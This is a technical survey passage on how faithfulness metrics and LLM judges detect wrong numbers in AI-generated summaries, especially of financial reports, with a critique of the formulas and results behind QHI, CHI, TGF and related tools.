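Bukkapatnam and Mehta (2026) propose a metric called STAF in *TabFaith*. It aligns each claim in a summary with table cells and uses entailment to test whether the cells support the claim, without needing a reference summary. They also built a benchmark of 2,400 annotated examples with five types of error, including wrong values, facts from the wrong row or column, and mixed-up time periods. The tables come from Wikipedia, financial reports, clinical notes and business dashboards.

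STAF's scores correlated at 0.94 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.60 for PARENT, an older metric for text generated from tables, and 0.24 for BLEU, which counts shared phrases. PARENT and BLEU are weak baselines because neither tests whether a number is in the right row or column. The result supports checking numbers against table cells, but it doesn't show that STAF would outperform a modern entailment metric given the same tables. STAF also relies on an entailment model to compare values, and such models can make errors over a difference as small as a missing comma.

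Numbers in running text have no headings, so a program has to infer their context. For company filings, *VeriFin* (2026) instead gets this context from XBRL, a system of computer-readable tags that record the item, company, period and unit of a reported figure. Contracts and clinical notes usually don't have such tags.

### Deciding when two numbers match

Katwe and colleagues call their metric for numbers the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI). It accepts a match in any of four ways:

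- Exact: the values are the same after formatting, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
- Approximate: the values differ by no more than 5%.
- Derived: arithmetic on source values gives the summary's value, as when quarterly revenues of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion give $2.5 billion for the half-year.
- Temporal: two expressions refer to the same date, as with "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

One successful match is enough, so a strict rule offers no protection if a looser one accepts the number.

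#### Rounding

The 5% tolerance is meant to allow for rounding, but it also accepts errors that rounding would not produce. For example, a summary that reports operating income of $430 million passes when the figure in the source is $410 million, because the difference is about 4.9%.

A better rule takes the summary's own precision into account. If the summary gives a value s to the nearest unit u, the source's value v should satisfy

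|s − v| ≤ u/2

For "$3.4 billion", u is $0.1 billion, so the source value can be anywhere from $3.35 billion to $3.45 billion. For "$430 million", even a u as large as $10 million allows only $425 million to $435 million, and the rule rejects the figure because the source value is outside that range. The rule accepts "about 10%" for a calculated 9.9%. Round numbers are ambiguous, because "$400 million" could be precise to the nearest million or the nearest hundred million.

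Checkers built on language models can be vague about how close two numbers must be to match. The instructions in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) tell a model to accept approximate matches, such as 4.8 and 5. Rounding 4.8 to 5 is correct, but the instructions set no limit on the difference, so whether $430 million counts as a match for $410 million depends on the model.

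A tolerance is also more likely to let a wrong number through as the source gets longer. Suppose a report contains 300 amounts of money, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1,000 to $10 billion. An amount invented at random within this range would have about an 85% chance of being within 5% of at least one of them. Real amounts aren't spread so evenly, but the calculation shows that a match without context is weak evidence that a number is right.

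#### Derived numbers

QHI accepts numbers that it can calculate from the source, so it does not mark the correct "about 10%" in the worked example as an error.

This works well for a short text. The five values in the worked example, excluding the years, form ten pairs. But an annual report's management discussion, with about 480 numbers, has nearly 115,000 pairs (480 × 479 / 2), and each pair can produce a sum, a difference, a ratio and a percentage change.

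Many of these results will match a fabricated number by chance. If one pair in 1,000 gave a result close enough to 18%, the program would find about 115 ways to derive an invented growth rate of 18%. Even if only one pair in 100,000 did, the program would have a 68% chance of finding at least one derivation, assuming the pairs are independent. Katwe and colleagues tested QHI on sources that averaged 3 to 11 quantities. Eleven quantities form only 55 pairs, so these tests would hardly reveal the problem.

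The remedy is to decide which calculation the claim implies before looking at the result. For example, "Operating income fell about 10% in fiscal 2025" implies calculating the percentage change in operating income from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) does something similar by translating each generated statement into a short Python program and running it on the source table. *VeriFin* accepts a value only if it follows from the tagged facts through an authorised formula. Both approaches test one calculation instead of searching for any that fits, but they depend on choosing the right values and formula.

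A system that writes the text can also record where each number came from. *DataSTORM* (2026), which writes reports from large databases, attaches the query to its numerical claims. One of the researchers checked 50 of these claims by hand. None of the queries retrieved the wrong evidence, though three were unclear. But five of the claims misreported the result of their query, and two more were uncertain. The recorded queries made these errors easy to check.

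### Scores that depend on a reference summary

The simplest way to turn the matches into a score is to calculate the share of the AI summary's numbers that the source supports. Some metrics also use a reference summary to measure whether the AI summary includes the numbers it should.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Long Text and Multi-Table Summarization*, defined three scores of this kind for FINDSum, a dataset of 21,125 annual reports. The references are sections in which a company's management discusses its results or its liquidity, and the source is the rest of the report. The scores are

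precision = numbers shared by summary and reference / numbers in the summary

coverage = numbers shared by summary and reference / numbers shared by source and reference

selection = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Coverage's denominator leaves out numbers in the reference summary that the source doesn't contain, because a summariser can't copy them. The numerator still counts such a number if the summary calculates it correctly, so coverage can exceed 100%.

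None of the three scores measures faithfulness. Precision compares the summary with the reference, so a correct number from the source lowers precision if the reference omits it. The scores also don't account for context, even though FINDSum stores every table value with its row name, column name and date.

The best selection scores in the original experiments were 27.0% for liquidity and 22.6% for results. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores for summaries by GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. Four ways of using the model with text and tables gave between 23.5% and 27.1%. The references contain on average 24 to 32 numbers, chosen from hundreds, and another writer could reasonably choose differently, so these scores do not mean that three quarters of the numbers were wrong.

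In the same study, Zhou and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference. A language model compares each claim with evidence from the source, and a correct value attached to the wrong measure, company, unit or period doesn't get full credit.

### How the Quantity Hallucination Index works

QHI compares the numbers in the source (I), the reference (R) and the generated summary (G). In the formulas below, each single letter is how many numbers that text contains. IR, IG and RG are how many numbers two texts share, and IRG is how many all three share.

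| Factor | What it is meant to measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| QEF, extractiveness | Numbers in all three texts | 3 × IRG / (I + R + G) |
| QPH, positive hallucination | Numbers in the reference and summary but not the source | 2 × RG / (R + G) |
| QOF, over-focus | Source numbers in the summary that the reference left out | 2 × IG / (I + G) |
| QNH, negative hallucination | Numbers found only in the summary | (G − RG − IG + IRG) / G |
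| QLF, lost focus | Reference numbers that the summary left out | (R − IR + IRG) / (R + G) |

The first two factors count as good and the other three as bad. QHI combines them with a softmax, a formula that raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each factor:

QHI = (e^QPH + e^QEF) / (e^QPH + e^QEF + e^QNH + e^QOF + e^QLF)

Higher QHI scores are supposed to mean fewer hallucinated numbers. If the source, reference and summary contain exactly the same numbers, QEF, QPH and QOF are all 1, QNH is 0 and QLF is 0.5, so QHI is 0.50. If the summary contains one fabricated number and no other numbers, QNH is 1. If the source also contains all the reference's numbers, the other factors are 0 and QHI is 0.30.

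A perfect summary scores only about 0.5, because e^0 is 1, so even a bad factor of zero adds 1 to the denominator. If every factor is between 0 and 1, the score can't exceed 2e/(2e + 3), or about 0.64. Under the published formulas the maximum is lower, about 0.51, because the numbers that raise QEF also raise QOF.

Yet in one of the paper's case studies, a medical summary with a correct figure of 25% has a QHI of 0.95, which is impossible under the formula. Another gives 0.36 for the summary that reports growth of 18% instead of 12%. That score is possible, though the formula gives 0.42 if the source and reference contain only the 12% and the $3.4 billion. Either the formulas or the case studies must be wrong.

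#### Two factors that don't fit their descriptions

QOF is supposed to count source numbers that the reference left out, but its formula counts all source numbers in the summary, including those also in the reference. QLF is supposed to rise when the summary leaves out numbers from the reference, but its formula makes it fall when those numbers are in the source.

To see the effect, suppose the reference summary is "Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion, and operating income fell to $410 million." The table below leaves out the years. Its last column replaces the two faulty formulas with ones that fit the descriptions: 2 × (IG − IRG) / (I + G) for QOF and (R − RG) / (R + G) for QLF.

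| Summary | FINDSum selection | QHI as published | QHI with two factors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion, and operating income fell to $410 million. (Correct) | 1.00 | 0.511 | 0.624 |
| The same, but with operating income of $430 million. (Wrong value) | 0.67 | 0.511 | 0.624 |
| The same as the correct summary, but with growth of 18%. (Fabricated number) | 0.67 | 0.453 | 0.507 |
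| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion, and operating income was $455 million in fiscal 2025. (Context mismatch) | 0.67 | 0.449 | 0.515 |
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion, and operating income had been $455 million in fiscal 2024. (Correct, but not in the reference) | 0.67 | 0.449 | 0.515 |
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion. (Omission) | 0.80 | 0.487 | 0.557 |

QHI doesn't flag the $430 million because of the 5% tolerance. It gives the wrong and right uses of $455 million the same score, and both lose marks only because that amount isn't in the reference. As published, QHI scores the correct statement about fiscal 2024 slightly below the fabricated growth rate. Correcting the two factors reverses that order, but it doesn't fix the problems caused by the tolerance or the missing context.

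The differences in score shrink in longer documents. If a report has 480 numbers and the summary has the same 11 as the reference, QHI as published is 0.506. Replacing one of the 11 with a fabricated number lowers it to 0.488. A user would struggle to choose a threshold that reliably separates these scores, especially because including a correct number that the reference left out also lowers the score.

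#### What the reference adds and costs

The reference allows QHI to penalise omissions, which a comparison with the source alone can't do. Katwe and colleagues give the example of a bank that reports revenue of $42.4 billion, up 21%, net interest income of $22.9 billion and loan loss provisions of $1.5 billion. MiniCheck gives a perfect score to a summary that leaves out the provisions. If the source and reference both contain all four numbers, the omission lowers QHI from 0.50 to 0.49. The paper says the lost focus factor catches such omissions, but under the published formula that factor improves here, falling from 0.50 to 0.43. QHI drops because the two good factors both fall.

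But a reference summary is expensive to produce, and most documents people want to summarise don't have one. It also reflects one writer's choice of what matters, so QHI gives a lower score to a good summary written for a reader with other needs.

A reference can contain unsupported numbers too. QPH rewards a summary for repeating a number from the reference even when the source doesn't contain it. Katwe and colleagues describe this as beneficial abstraction, but it is an error under the narrow test of faithfulness. Their news articles come from XSum, and nearly one in five XSum summaries in an earlier hand-checked sample had an unsupported number.

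An alternative is to give a summary two separate scores, one for whether the source supports its claims and one for whether it includes every fact on a list of needed ones. An entailment classifier can do this. A low score then shows whether the summary made unsupported claims or left out needed facts.

### Combining numbers with names and relations

The Composite Hallucination Index (CHI) combines QHI with a score for named entities (EHI) and one for relations between them (RHI*):

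CHI = 3 / (1/EHI + 1/QHI + 1/RHI*)

This is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. A user can also see from the three separate scores what kind of error to look for.

EHI uses the same formula as QHI, so it can't exceed 0.64 either. RHI* has a fourth bad factor, which lowers its limit to 0.58. CHI therefore can't exceed 0.62. The case study with the invented 18% growth has a CHI of 0.61, almost the maximum, because the paper gives EHI as 0.92 and RHI* as 0.89, both above their limits.

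CHI leaves out any score that can't be calculated. If the source contains no numbers, CHI excludes QHI and averages the other two scores. That could hide some of the clearest fabrications, since any figure in a summary of such a source has no support. The fine-tuned financial models described earlier invented amounts in nearly all their summaries of texts without absolute figures. A summary without numbers causes a similar problem, because QNH then requires dividing by zero. If CHI excludes QHI in that case too, a summariser can avoid the numerical check by omitting every figure.

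CHI correlated only weakly with human ratings of individual summaries, so it isn't suitable for deciding which summaries need correction, even if it helps rank summarisers.

### Correcting the numbers

Publishers of summaries need to correct wrong figures as well as count them. Kim and Jung's CARE (2025) is a framework for correcting numerical hallucinations in financial texts written by language models. Katwe and colleagues distinguish CARE from their own metric because CARE deals with retrieval over several turns of a conversation, rather than summaries of a single document.

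*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) also detects and edits errors in financial answers, using the supplied context and a user-defined list of error types. Bukkapatnam and Mehta's correction method, CAVE, uses STAF to find an unsupported claim, traces it to a table cell and rewrites only the faulty words. It raised STAF scores by an average of 0.14 across five language models, and by 0.17 for numerical errors. As with LongSumEval, the same metric was used to guide the corrections and to measure the gain.

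Other researchers check the numbers while a model is still working. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which models cite a table value wrongly or omit it, despite reading the table's structure correctly. They found such errors in every model they tested, from 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect the errors, and it helped larger models avoid them. The detector's average F1, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 78.2%.

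At that level, a corrector that acts on every flag would sometimes change a correct number. Derived numbers are especially at risk. If the corrector can't find "about 10%" in the source and replaces it with the only percentage there, 12%, the summary will say that operating income fell 12%. That figure would pass a digit comparison, but in the source it is the growth rate of revenue.

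## Language models as judges of each claim

A language model can also judge directly whether a passage from the source supports a claim in the summary. It can recognise that "operating profit" means operating income, which a program that matches exact names would miss, and it can give reasons for its verdict.

Most current methods check one claim at a time, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims that each state one fact.
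2. A search step fetches the parts of the source that are most relevant to each claim.
3. The judge gives a verdict on each claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

The approach comes from FActScore, a metric that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to summaries of stories and scores each summary by the share of its claims that the judge accepts.

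Take the summary "Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025, while operating income was $455 million." The first step should produce three claims:

- Revenue grew 12% in fiscal 2025.
- Revenue was $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025.
- Operating income was $455 million in fiscal 2025.

The last claim uses the previous year's figure. A judge that gets all three verdicts right scores the summary two out of three, and an editor can see which number to correct.

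When a document is long, the judge is given only the parts that the search step finds. Jeong and colleagues describe a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* which wrongly states that Sauron is pursuing Gandalf. An ordinary judge gave the summary 100%. The score fell to 75% when the evidence also included a list of the relationships between characters. For a number from a table, the equivalent evidence would be the row label, the column heading and any note such as "in thousands".

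The scoring formula in the last step can also hide errors. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a set of financial language models, has a judge label each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. Its faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as supported. A summary with seven supported claims, two ambiguous ones and one contradicted one scores 0.9, although the judge found clear support for only seven of the ten claims. The judge could easily label a correct value with an unclear time period as ambiguous.

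### What the instructions count as an error

The prompt determines what a judge counts as a wrong number. The ten-category prompt of Pawar and colleagues defines a numerical error as "incorrect numbers, percentages, or dates", so a wrong year could count as either a numerical error or temporal confusion, another of the categories. The prompt has no rule for how much rounding to accept or for numbers calculated from those in the source, so the judge has to decide whether "about 10%" is acceptable for a fall of 9.9%. None of the ten categories covers a missing figure.

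The researchers gave the judge, GPT-4.1, a list of the source's key facts. They had this list because a language model had written the financial texts, each about 500 words long, and listed the key facts at the same time. A company checking summaries of real annual reports would rarely have such a list.

GPT-4.1 judges each summary twice, and the summary counts as faulty if GPT-4.1 finds an error either time. This rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If a single verdict had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, two independent verdicts would have a recall of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. Two verdicts from the same model with the same prompt aren't independent, so the real changes would be smaller. Pawar and colleagues used the combined verdicts as the correct answers when they tested other detectors, which never saw the source. Any false alarm by GPT-4.1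 would count against a detector that had rightly passed the summary.

### FACTS Grounding: one verdict for the whole answer

FACTS Grounding applies a stricter rule. In the latest version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each label the whole answer. The answer passes only if every claim in it has support in the document or needs none, so one wrong number fails it. The benchmark averages the two judges' pass rates, partly because models tend to favour their own output.

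The judges also check whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, an answer that mentions only "challenges" fails even though it is faithful to the source. Without this check, a model could improve its score by leaving out specific facts, including numbers.

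The benchmark is a weak test of derived numbers, because the people who wrote the requests had instructions to avoid mathematical reasoning. Its verdicts also don't separate wrong numbers from other errors.

The researchers compared two versions of the judges' prompt on 320 answers that people had labelled. They describe the revision as slight, but it changed GPT-5's verdicts considerably. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

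| Prompt for GPT-5 | Unsupported answers flagged (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 (28%) | 18 (7%) |
| Revised | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

They chose the revised prompt because it scored higher on a measure that gives both kinds of answer equal weight. Every model on the leaderboard would have looked more faithful if the same judge had used the original prompt. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's prompt.

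### Table-Grounded Faithfulness

Checking facts separately can miss an error in how a summary connects them. Zhou and colleagues designed Table-Grounded Faithfulness (TGF) to catch summaries that join a correct figure to a correct explanation of something else.

One of their examples comes from the 2015 annual report of Commerce Bancshares, an American bank. The report attributes a $25.7 million rise in total revenue to growth in interest income and other income. Separately, it attributes a fall in the bank's net yield, from 3.00% to 2.94%, to low interest rates. One summariser wrote that revenue had risen by $25.7 million because low rates had reduced the yield. The figure is correct, and low rates did reduce the yield, but that doesn't explain the rise in revenue.

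If the first step separated the figure from the explanation, both claims would pass. TGF therefore keeps them together whenever the summary explicitly connects them. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then rates each claim on the dimensions that apply:

- Numeric grounding (N) is whether the evidence supports the value along with its measure, company, unit, direction and period.
- Analysis support (A) is whether the evidence supports the trend, comparison or explanation.
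- Relation consistency (R) is whether the evidence supports the connection between the figure and the explanation.

Ratings run from 1 for unsupported or contradicted to 5 for fully supported. The judge rates each claim three times. TGF rescales every rating to between 0 and 1 and averages the three:

dimension score = average of (rating − 1) / 4

A claim that contains only a figure gets its N score, and one that contains only an interpretation gets its A score. A claim that joins the two gets the lowest of its three scores:

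claim score = min(N, A, R)

The summary's score is the average over all its claims.

Suppose the judge consistently gives the claim about revenue and low rates a 5 for numeric grounding, a 4 for analysis support and a 2 for relation consistency. The rescaled scores are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim would pass if we used the mean but fail if we used the minimum. Using the minimum makes sense here because a correct figure doesn't make up for a false explanation.

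As with SummaC, taking the minimum makes the score more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, while averaging over the whole summary can still hide a bad claim.

Zhou and colleagues also built a summariser, LOOMSUM, that is meant to avoid false connections. It extracts claims from the text and tables, links figures to the passages that explain them, plans the summary before writing it, and uses a few example summaries as a guide. Running on GPT-5-nano, it got TGF scores of 71.4 out of 100 on the results sections of FINDSum, the dataset of annual reports, and 79.4 on the liquidity sections. The best alternative, which first retrieved relevant passages and table rows, got 69.5 and 76.3.

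LOOMSUM's lead shrank to about one point on results and two on liquidity when the researchers gave the alternative the same example summaries. The same team made the summariser and the metric, and both target the same error, so the benefit might be smaller on other metrics. The metric does have some independent support, because its relation scores followed human ratings more closely than two general faithfulness metrics did.

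### Why coverage matters too

TGF scores only the claims that a summary makes, so an omission doesn't lower it. TextRank, an old method that copies a few sentences from the source, had the highest TGF score on USTT, a set of short Chinese financial texts with tables. It scored 66.4, compared with 63.7 for LOOMSUM. In one case, the reference summary gave the latest dollar-yuan exchange rates, while TextRank copied a sentence about the interest rates that banks charge each other. That sentence was faithful to the source but didn't include the exchange rates.

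Zhou and colleagues therefore also report grounded coverage. For each claim in the reference summary, a judge finds the closest claim in the generated summary and rates how well the two match. The credit for that reference claim is

credit = match × faithfulness

with both values between 0 and 1. A perfect match with a faithfulness of 0.25 earns 0.25, and a reference claim with no counterpart earns nothing. The average over all the reference claims is the summary's coverage.

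The two scores can rank summarisers differently. On FINDSum's liquidity sections, the method that retrieved passages first scored higher on TGF than one that read the whole document (76.3 versus 69.3), but lower on coverage (14.8 versus 17.8).

But low coverage explains only part of TextRank's result. Its coverage on USTT was 19.1, almost the same as LOOMSUM's 19.8. Its selection score on USTT, which compares a summary's numbers with those in the reference, was further behind, at 21.4 against LOOMSUM's 27.4.

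TextRank's scores also raise a doubt about TGF. TextRank copies sentences word for word from the source, so its summaries should nearly always be faithful, yet it scored only 66.4 on USTT and 63.2 and 65.9 on the two parts of FINDSum. A copied sentence can mislead if it begins with "this increase" and the summary omits the sentence before it, but that is unlikely to explain scores this low. More likely, the search step missed the evidence for some claims or the judge rated supported claims too low. A TGF score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of a summary is wrong.

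### How judges go wrong on numbers

Splitting a summary into claims can remove the detail that makes a number wrong. If the third claim in the first example becomes "Operating income was $455 million", without the year, the judge will find that amount in the source and may accept it. The instructions in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* limit each claim to 120 characters, which may lead a model to cut units and periods. Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to keep them, but don't report how often it does.

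A judge may also rely on its training data instead of the source. If that data includes a company's later correction to its revenue, the judge might reject a faithful summary of the original report or accept an unfaithful one. TGF's prompt forbids outside knowledge, but the model may still use it. Researchers could measure the problem by changing well-known figures in a source and checking whether the judge follows the altered text. The texts that Pawar and colleagues used largely avoid the problem because the companies in them are fictional.

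A judge doesn't always give the same claim the same rating, so TGF averages three ratings. The average can hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 give the same rescaled score as ratings of 4, 4 and 3, about 0.67, even though the 1 means the judge found no support for the claim. Reporting the lowest and highest ratings would show which claims need rechecking. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

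A judge without tools has to do the calculation itself to check a derived number. *FinGround* (2026), a system for detecting errors in financial text, instead rebuilds the formula behind the number and recalculates the result. On calculated claims, its F1 was 18.9 points higher than that of SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among a model's own answers. SelfCheckGPT doesn't use the source, so this gap doesn't show how much the recalculation contributes. Numerical claims were *FinGround*'s weakest type, with an F1 of 88.1%, compared with 95.6% for claims about the attributes of companies and other entities.

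### Judges with tools

A more reliable division of labour may be for a language model to interpret the claim and a program to check it. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, do this for answers to financial questions:

1. A language model identifies the numbers behind the answer and quotes the evidence for each, with its period, unit and company.
2. A program discards any quote that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number.
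3. Fixed rules check the dates, sources, units, arithmetic and financial formula, as far as each applies.
4. The program accepts the answer if every check passes, rejects it if a check proves an error, and otherwise abstains.

Guan and colleagues compared *FinVerify* with a plain judge on five sets of answers. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

| Set of answers | Correct answers the judge rejected | Correct answers *FinVerify* rejected | *FinVerify* abstentions |
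|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (text and tables) | 333 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA (text and tables) | 338 | 13 | 39 |
| XBRLFiling (company accounts) | 247 | 17 | 4 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 22 | 6 | 17 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning (longer analyses) | 12 | 65 | 67 |

The judge was far too strict on the first four sets. On FinQA, 83.9% of the answers were correct, but only 37.7% of the judge's decisions were right, so accepting every answer would have been much more accurate. On the longer analyses, the same judge was too lenient and accepted 120 of the 190 wrong answers, while *FinVerify* accepted 21. On these analyses, the judge also read the steps behind each answer, which may have made wrong answers more convincing.

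The comparison isn't entirely fair, because *FinVerify* had extra company data on the last three sets. On FinQA and TAT-QA, both methods had only the text and table, so missing data can't explain the judge's many false rejections. But *FinVerify* rejected only 25 wrong answers on FinQA and four on TAT-QA.

*VeriFin* compares answers with tagged figures in company filings using a solver, a program that tests whether equations are consistent. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of its tests. When Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, answered 600 questions about filings, a plain language-model judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong answers, while *VeriFin* accepted 304 correct ones. Only three of GPT-5.5's 600 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted one of them. Three wrong answers are too few to show how well the judge detects errors.

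GPT-5.5 made more mistakes on TAT-DQA, a set of 403 questions about financial reports. The published rates imply that the judge accepted at least 400 of its answers, including 31 wrong ones. *VeriFin* accepted none of the wrong answers, rejecting 13 and abstaining on the rest. It also rejected 28 correct answers and abstained on 80 answers in all. The judge's decisions were right 92.1% of the time and *VeriFin*'s 91.3%. Because the judge accepted almost every answer, its accuracy mostly reflects how many answers were already correct and doesn't show that it can find wrong numbers.

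Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the model selects the wrong inputs. In one of *VeriFin*'s false rejections, the answer was correct for fiscal 2025, but the solver compared it with figures for fiscal 2026.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) therefore check each value separately from what it refers to. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about company filings. Of the 547 claims that failed at least one check, 394 passed the value check but failed the check on company, measure, period, unit or scope. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in a games company, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

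The program that made these checks had errors. Correcting them raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the second check from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed. After the corrections, an expert review suggested that about 20% of the failures and 5% of the passes on that check were still wrong.

### What a check costs

Checking a summary can cost much more than writing it. Summarising a results section with LOOMSUM cost $0.015 on average, while checking the summary with TGF cost $0.35, about 23 times as much. At that rate, checking one summariser on all 6,201 reports in that test set would cost roughly $2,200. Each check cost $0.13 for the liquidity sections and $0.07 for the short Chinese texts. Most of the expense comes from rating every claim three times, so a single rating would be much cheaper but less stable.

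A small specialised judge can check claims faster than a large general model. *FinGround* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. The smaller model retained 96.2% of GPT-4o's detection performance and took one-eighteenth of the time per claim.

A person still has to check the analyses on which a model judge abstains. *FinVerify* abstained on 67 of the 357 longer analyses, or nearly one in five.

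## How far the metrics agree with human readers

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with ratings from people who have read both the source and the summary. Most of these comparisons use news articles and ratings of overall quality, so they provide little evidence about numbers. The most direct evidence on numbers comes from one small study of financial summaries, in which a judge model's scores agreed moderately well with human ratings. In other experiments, many metrics' scores changed even when the facts in a summary stayed the same.

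### Measuring agreement

Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. Suppose people rank four summarisers A, B, C, D, from most to least faithful, and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

B and C are each one place off, so Σd² is 2. With n = 4, ρ is 0.8. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both rankings put five of the six pairs in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both measures range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

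A judge that always rated summaries one point lower than people did would still have a perfect correlation with them. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between annotators, penalises such differences:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The correction for chance matters when most ratings are the same. If two raters each gave a 5 to a random 80% of summaries and a 4 to the rest, they would agree on 68% of them by chance, but alpha would be about 0.

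### Whole summarisers and single summaries

To measure system-level agreement, researchers average the metric's scores and the human ratings for each summariser, then correlate the two sets of averages. For summary-level agreement, they correlate the scores and ratings of individual summaries. A company choosing between two models needs a metric with high system-level agreement, while an editor looking for the summary with the wrong profit figure needs one with high summary-level agreement.

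A metric's scores can correlate weakly with quality on single summaries but strongly when averaged over many summaries from each summariser. Suppose each score is the summariser's true quality plus random noise, and the noise has five times the standard deviation of quality. The correlation between single scores and quality is then 1/√(1 + 25), or about 0.20. Averaging over 100 summaries makes the noise ten times smaller and raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89.

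Averaging also hides inconsistency among human raters. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which inconsistent annotation hardly affected the ranking of summarisers but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable.

### What SummEval measures

SummEval is the usual benchmark for comparing metrics with human ratings. It contains 1,600 summaries, which 16 summarisation models produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Only the consistency rating concerns faithfulness, and it covers every kind of statement, not just numbers.

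One journalist's summary in the collection gives 7 April as the date of an incident over the Baltic Sea. The experts gave the summary an average of 1.7 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Fabbri and colleagues mention "unreferenced dates" among the faults of such summaries, but the experts' rating doesn't show how much the date contributed to the low score.

The summaries also contain few errors. Katwe and colleagues report that 81.6% of them have the top consistency score, which leaves about 294 with any fault. If a fifth of those faults involved quantities, roughly the share that Katwe and colleagues found in other news summaries, only about 60 summaries would test a metric's handling of numbers. In about two thirds of random pairs, both summaries would have the top score, so the human ratings couldn't rank one above the other.

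The summarisers in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019, and many of them copied heavily from their sources. Fabbri and colleagues included a statistic called density, the average length of the copied passages that a summary's words belong to. Density doesn't check facts, but its system-level Kendall correlation with expert consistency ratings was 0.65, the third highest of 34 measures. It put about 82% of pairs of summarisers in the same order as the experts did. A metric can therefore do well on SummEval by rewarding copied text, which would be little help with a modern summary that rewords its source and includes calculated growth rates.

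Current judge models agree with the experts fairly well on consistency in this benchmark, but not on fluency. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models with the median expert rating on 320 of the summaries. For consistency, alpha was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 3.5. For fluency, it was negative for both, possibly because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

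Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the expert ratings from the models' internal states. On the consistency ratings, this raised alpha to 0.69 for Qwen but lowered it to 0.56 for Gemma. A judge's stated score can therefore leave out some of the relevant information in the model's internal states. However, the training and test summaries shared articles and summarisers, which may have made the ratings easier to predict.

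### The results for the Composite Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues used SummEval to test CHI and its three component scores, for entities (EHI), relations (RHI*) and quantities (QHI). They compared these metrics with MiniCheck and ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| Metric | Summarisers: average of four qualities | Summarisers: relevance | Summarisers: consistency | Single summaries: consistency |
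|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| EHI | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| RHI* | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 | not reported |
| QHI | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.13 | not reported |
| MiniCheck | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The headline result of 0.66 is based on an average of four qualities, three of which have nothing to do with faithfulness. Against consistency alone, CHI reached 0.25 and the quantity index 0.07. CHI followed relevance most closely, probably because it compares each summary with a reference and gives higher scores to summaries that choose the same content. ROUGE-2 shows the same pattern for the same reason.

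Sixteen summarisers are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.66 runs from about 0.24 to 0.87, which includes every other result in that column. The interval for the quantity index's 0.07 runs from about −0.44 to 0.55, so the true relationship could be moderately positive or moderately negative.

On single summaries, CHI's agreement with human readers was 0.08, lower than the 0.14 for ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording. AlignScore reached 0.14 and SummaC 0.13. MiniCheck was much higher at 0.38, but that agreement is still too weak for an editor to rely on MiniCheck's score alone.

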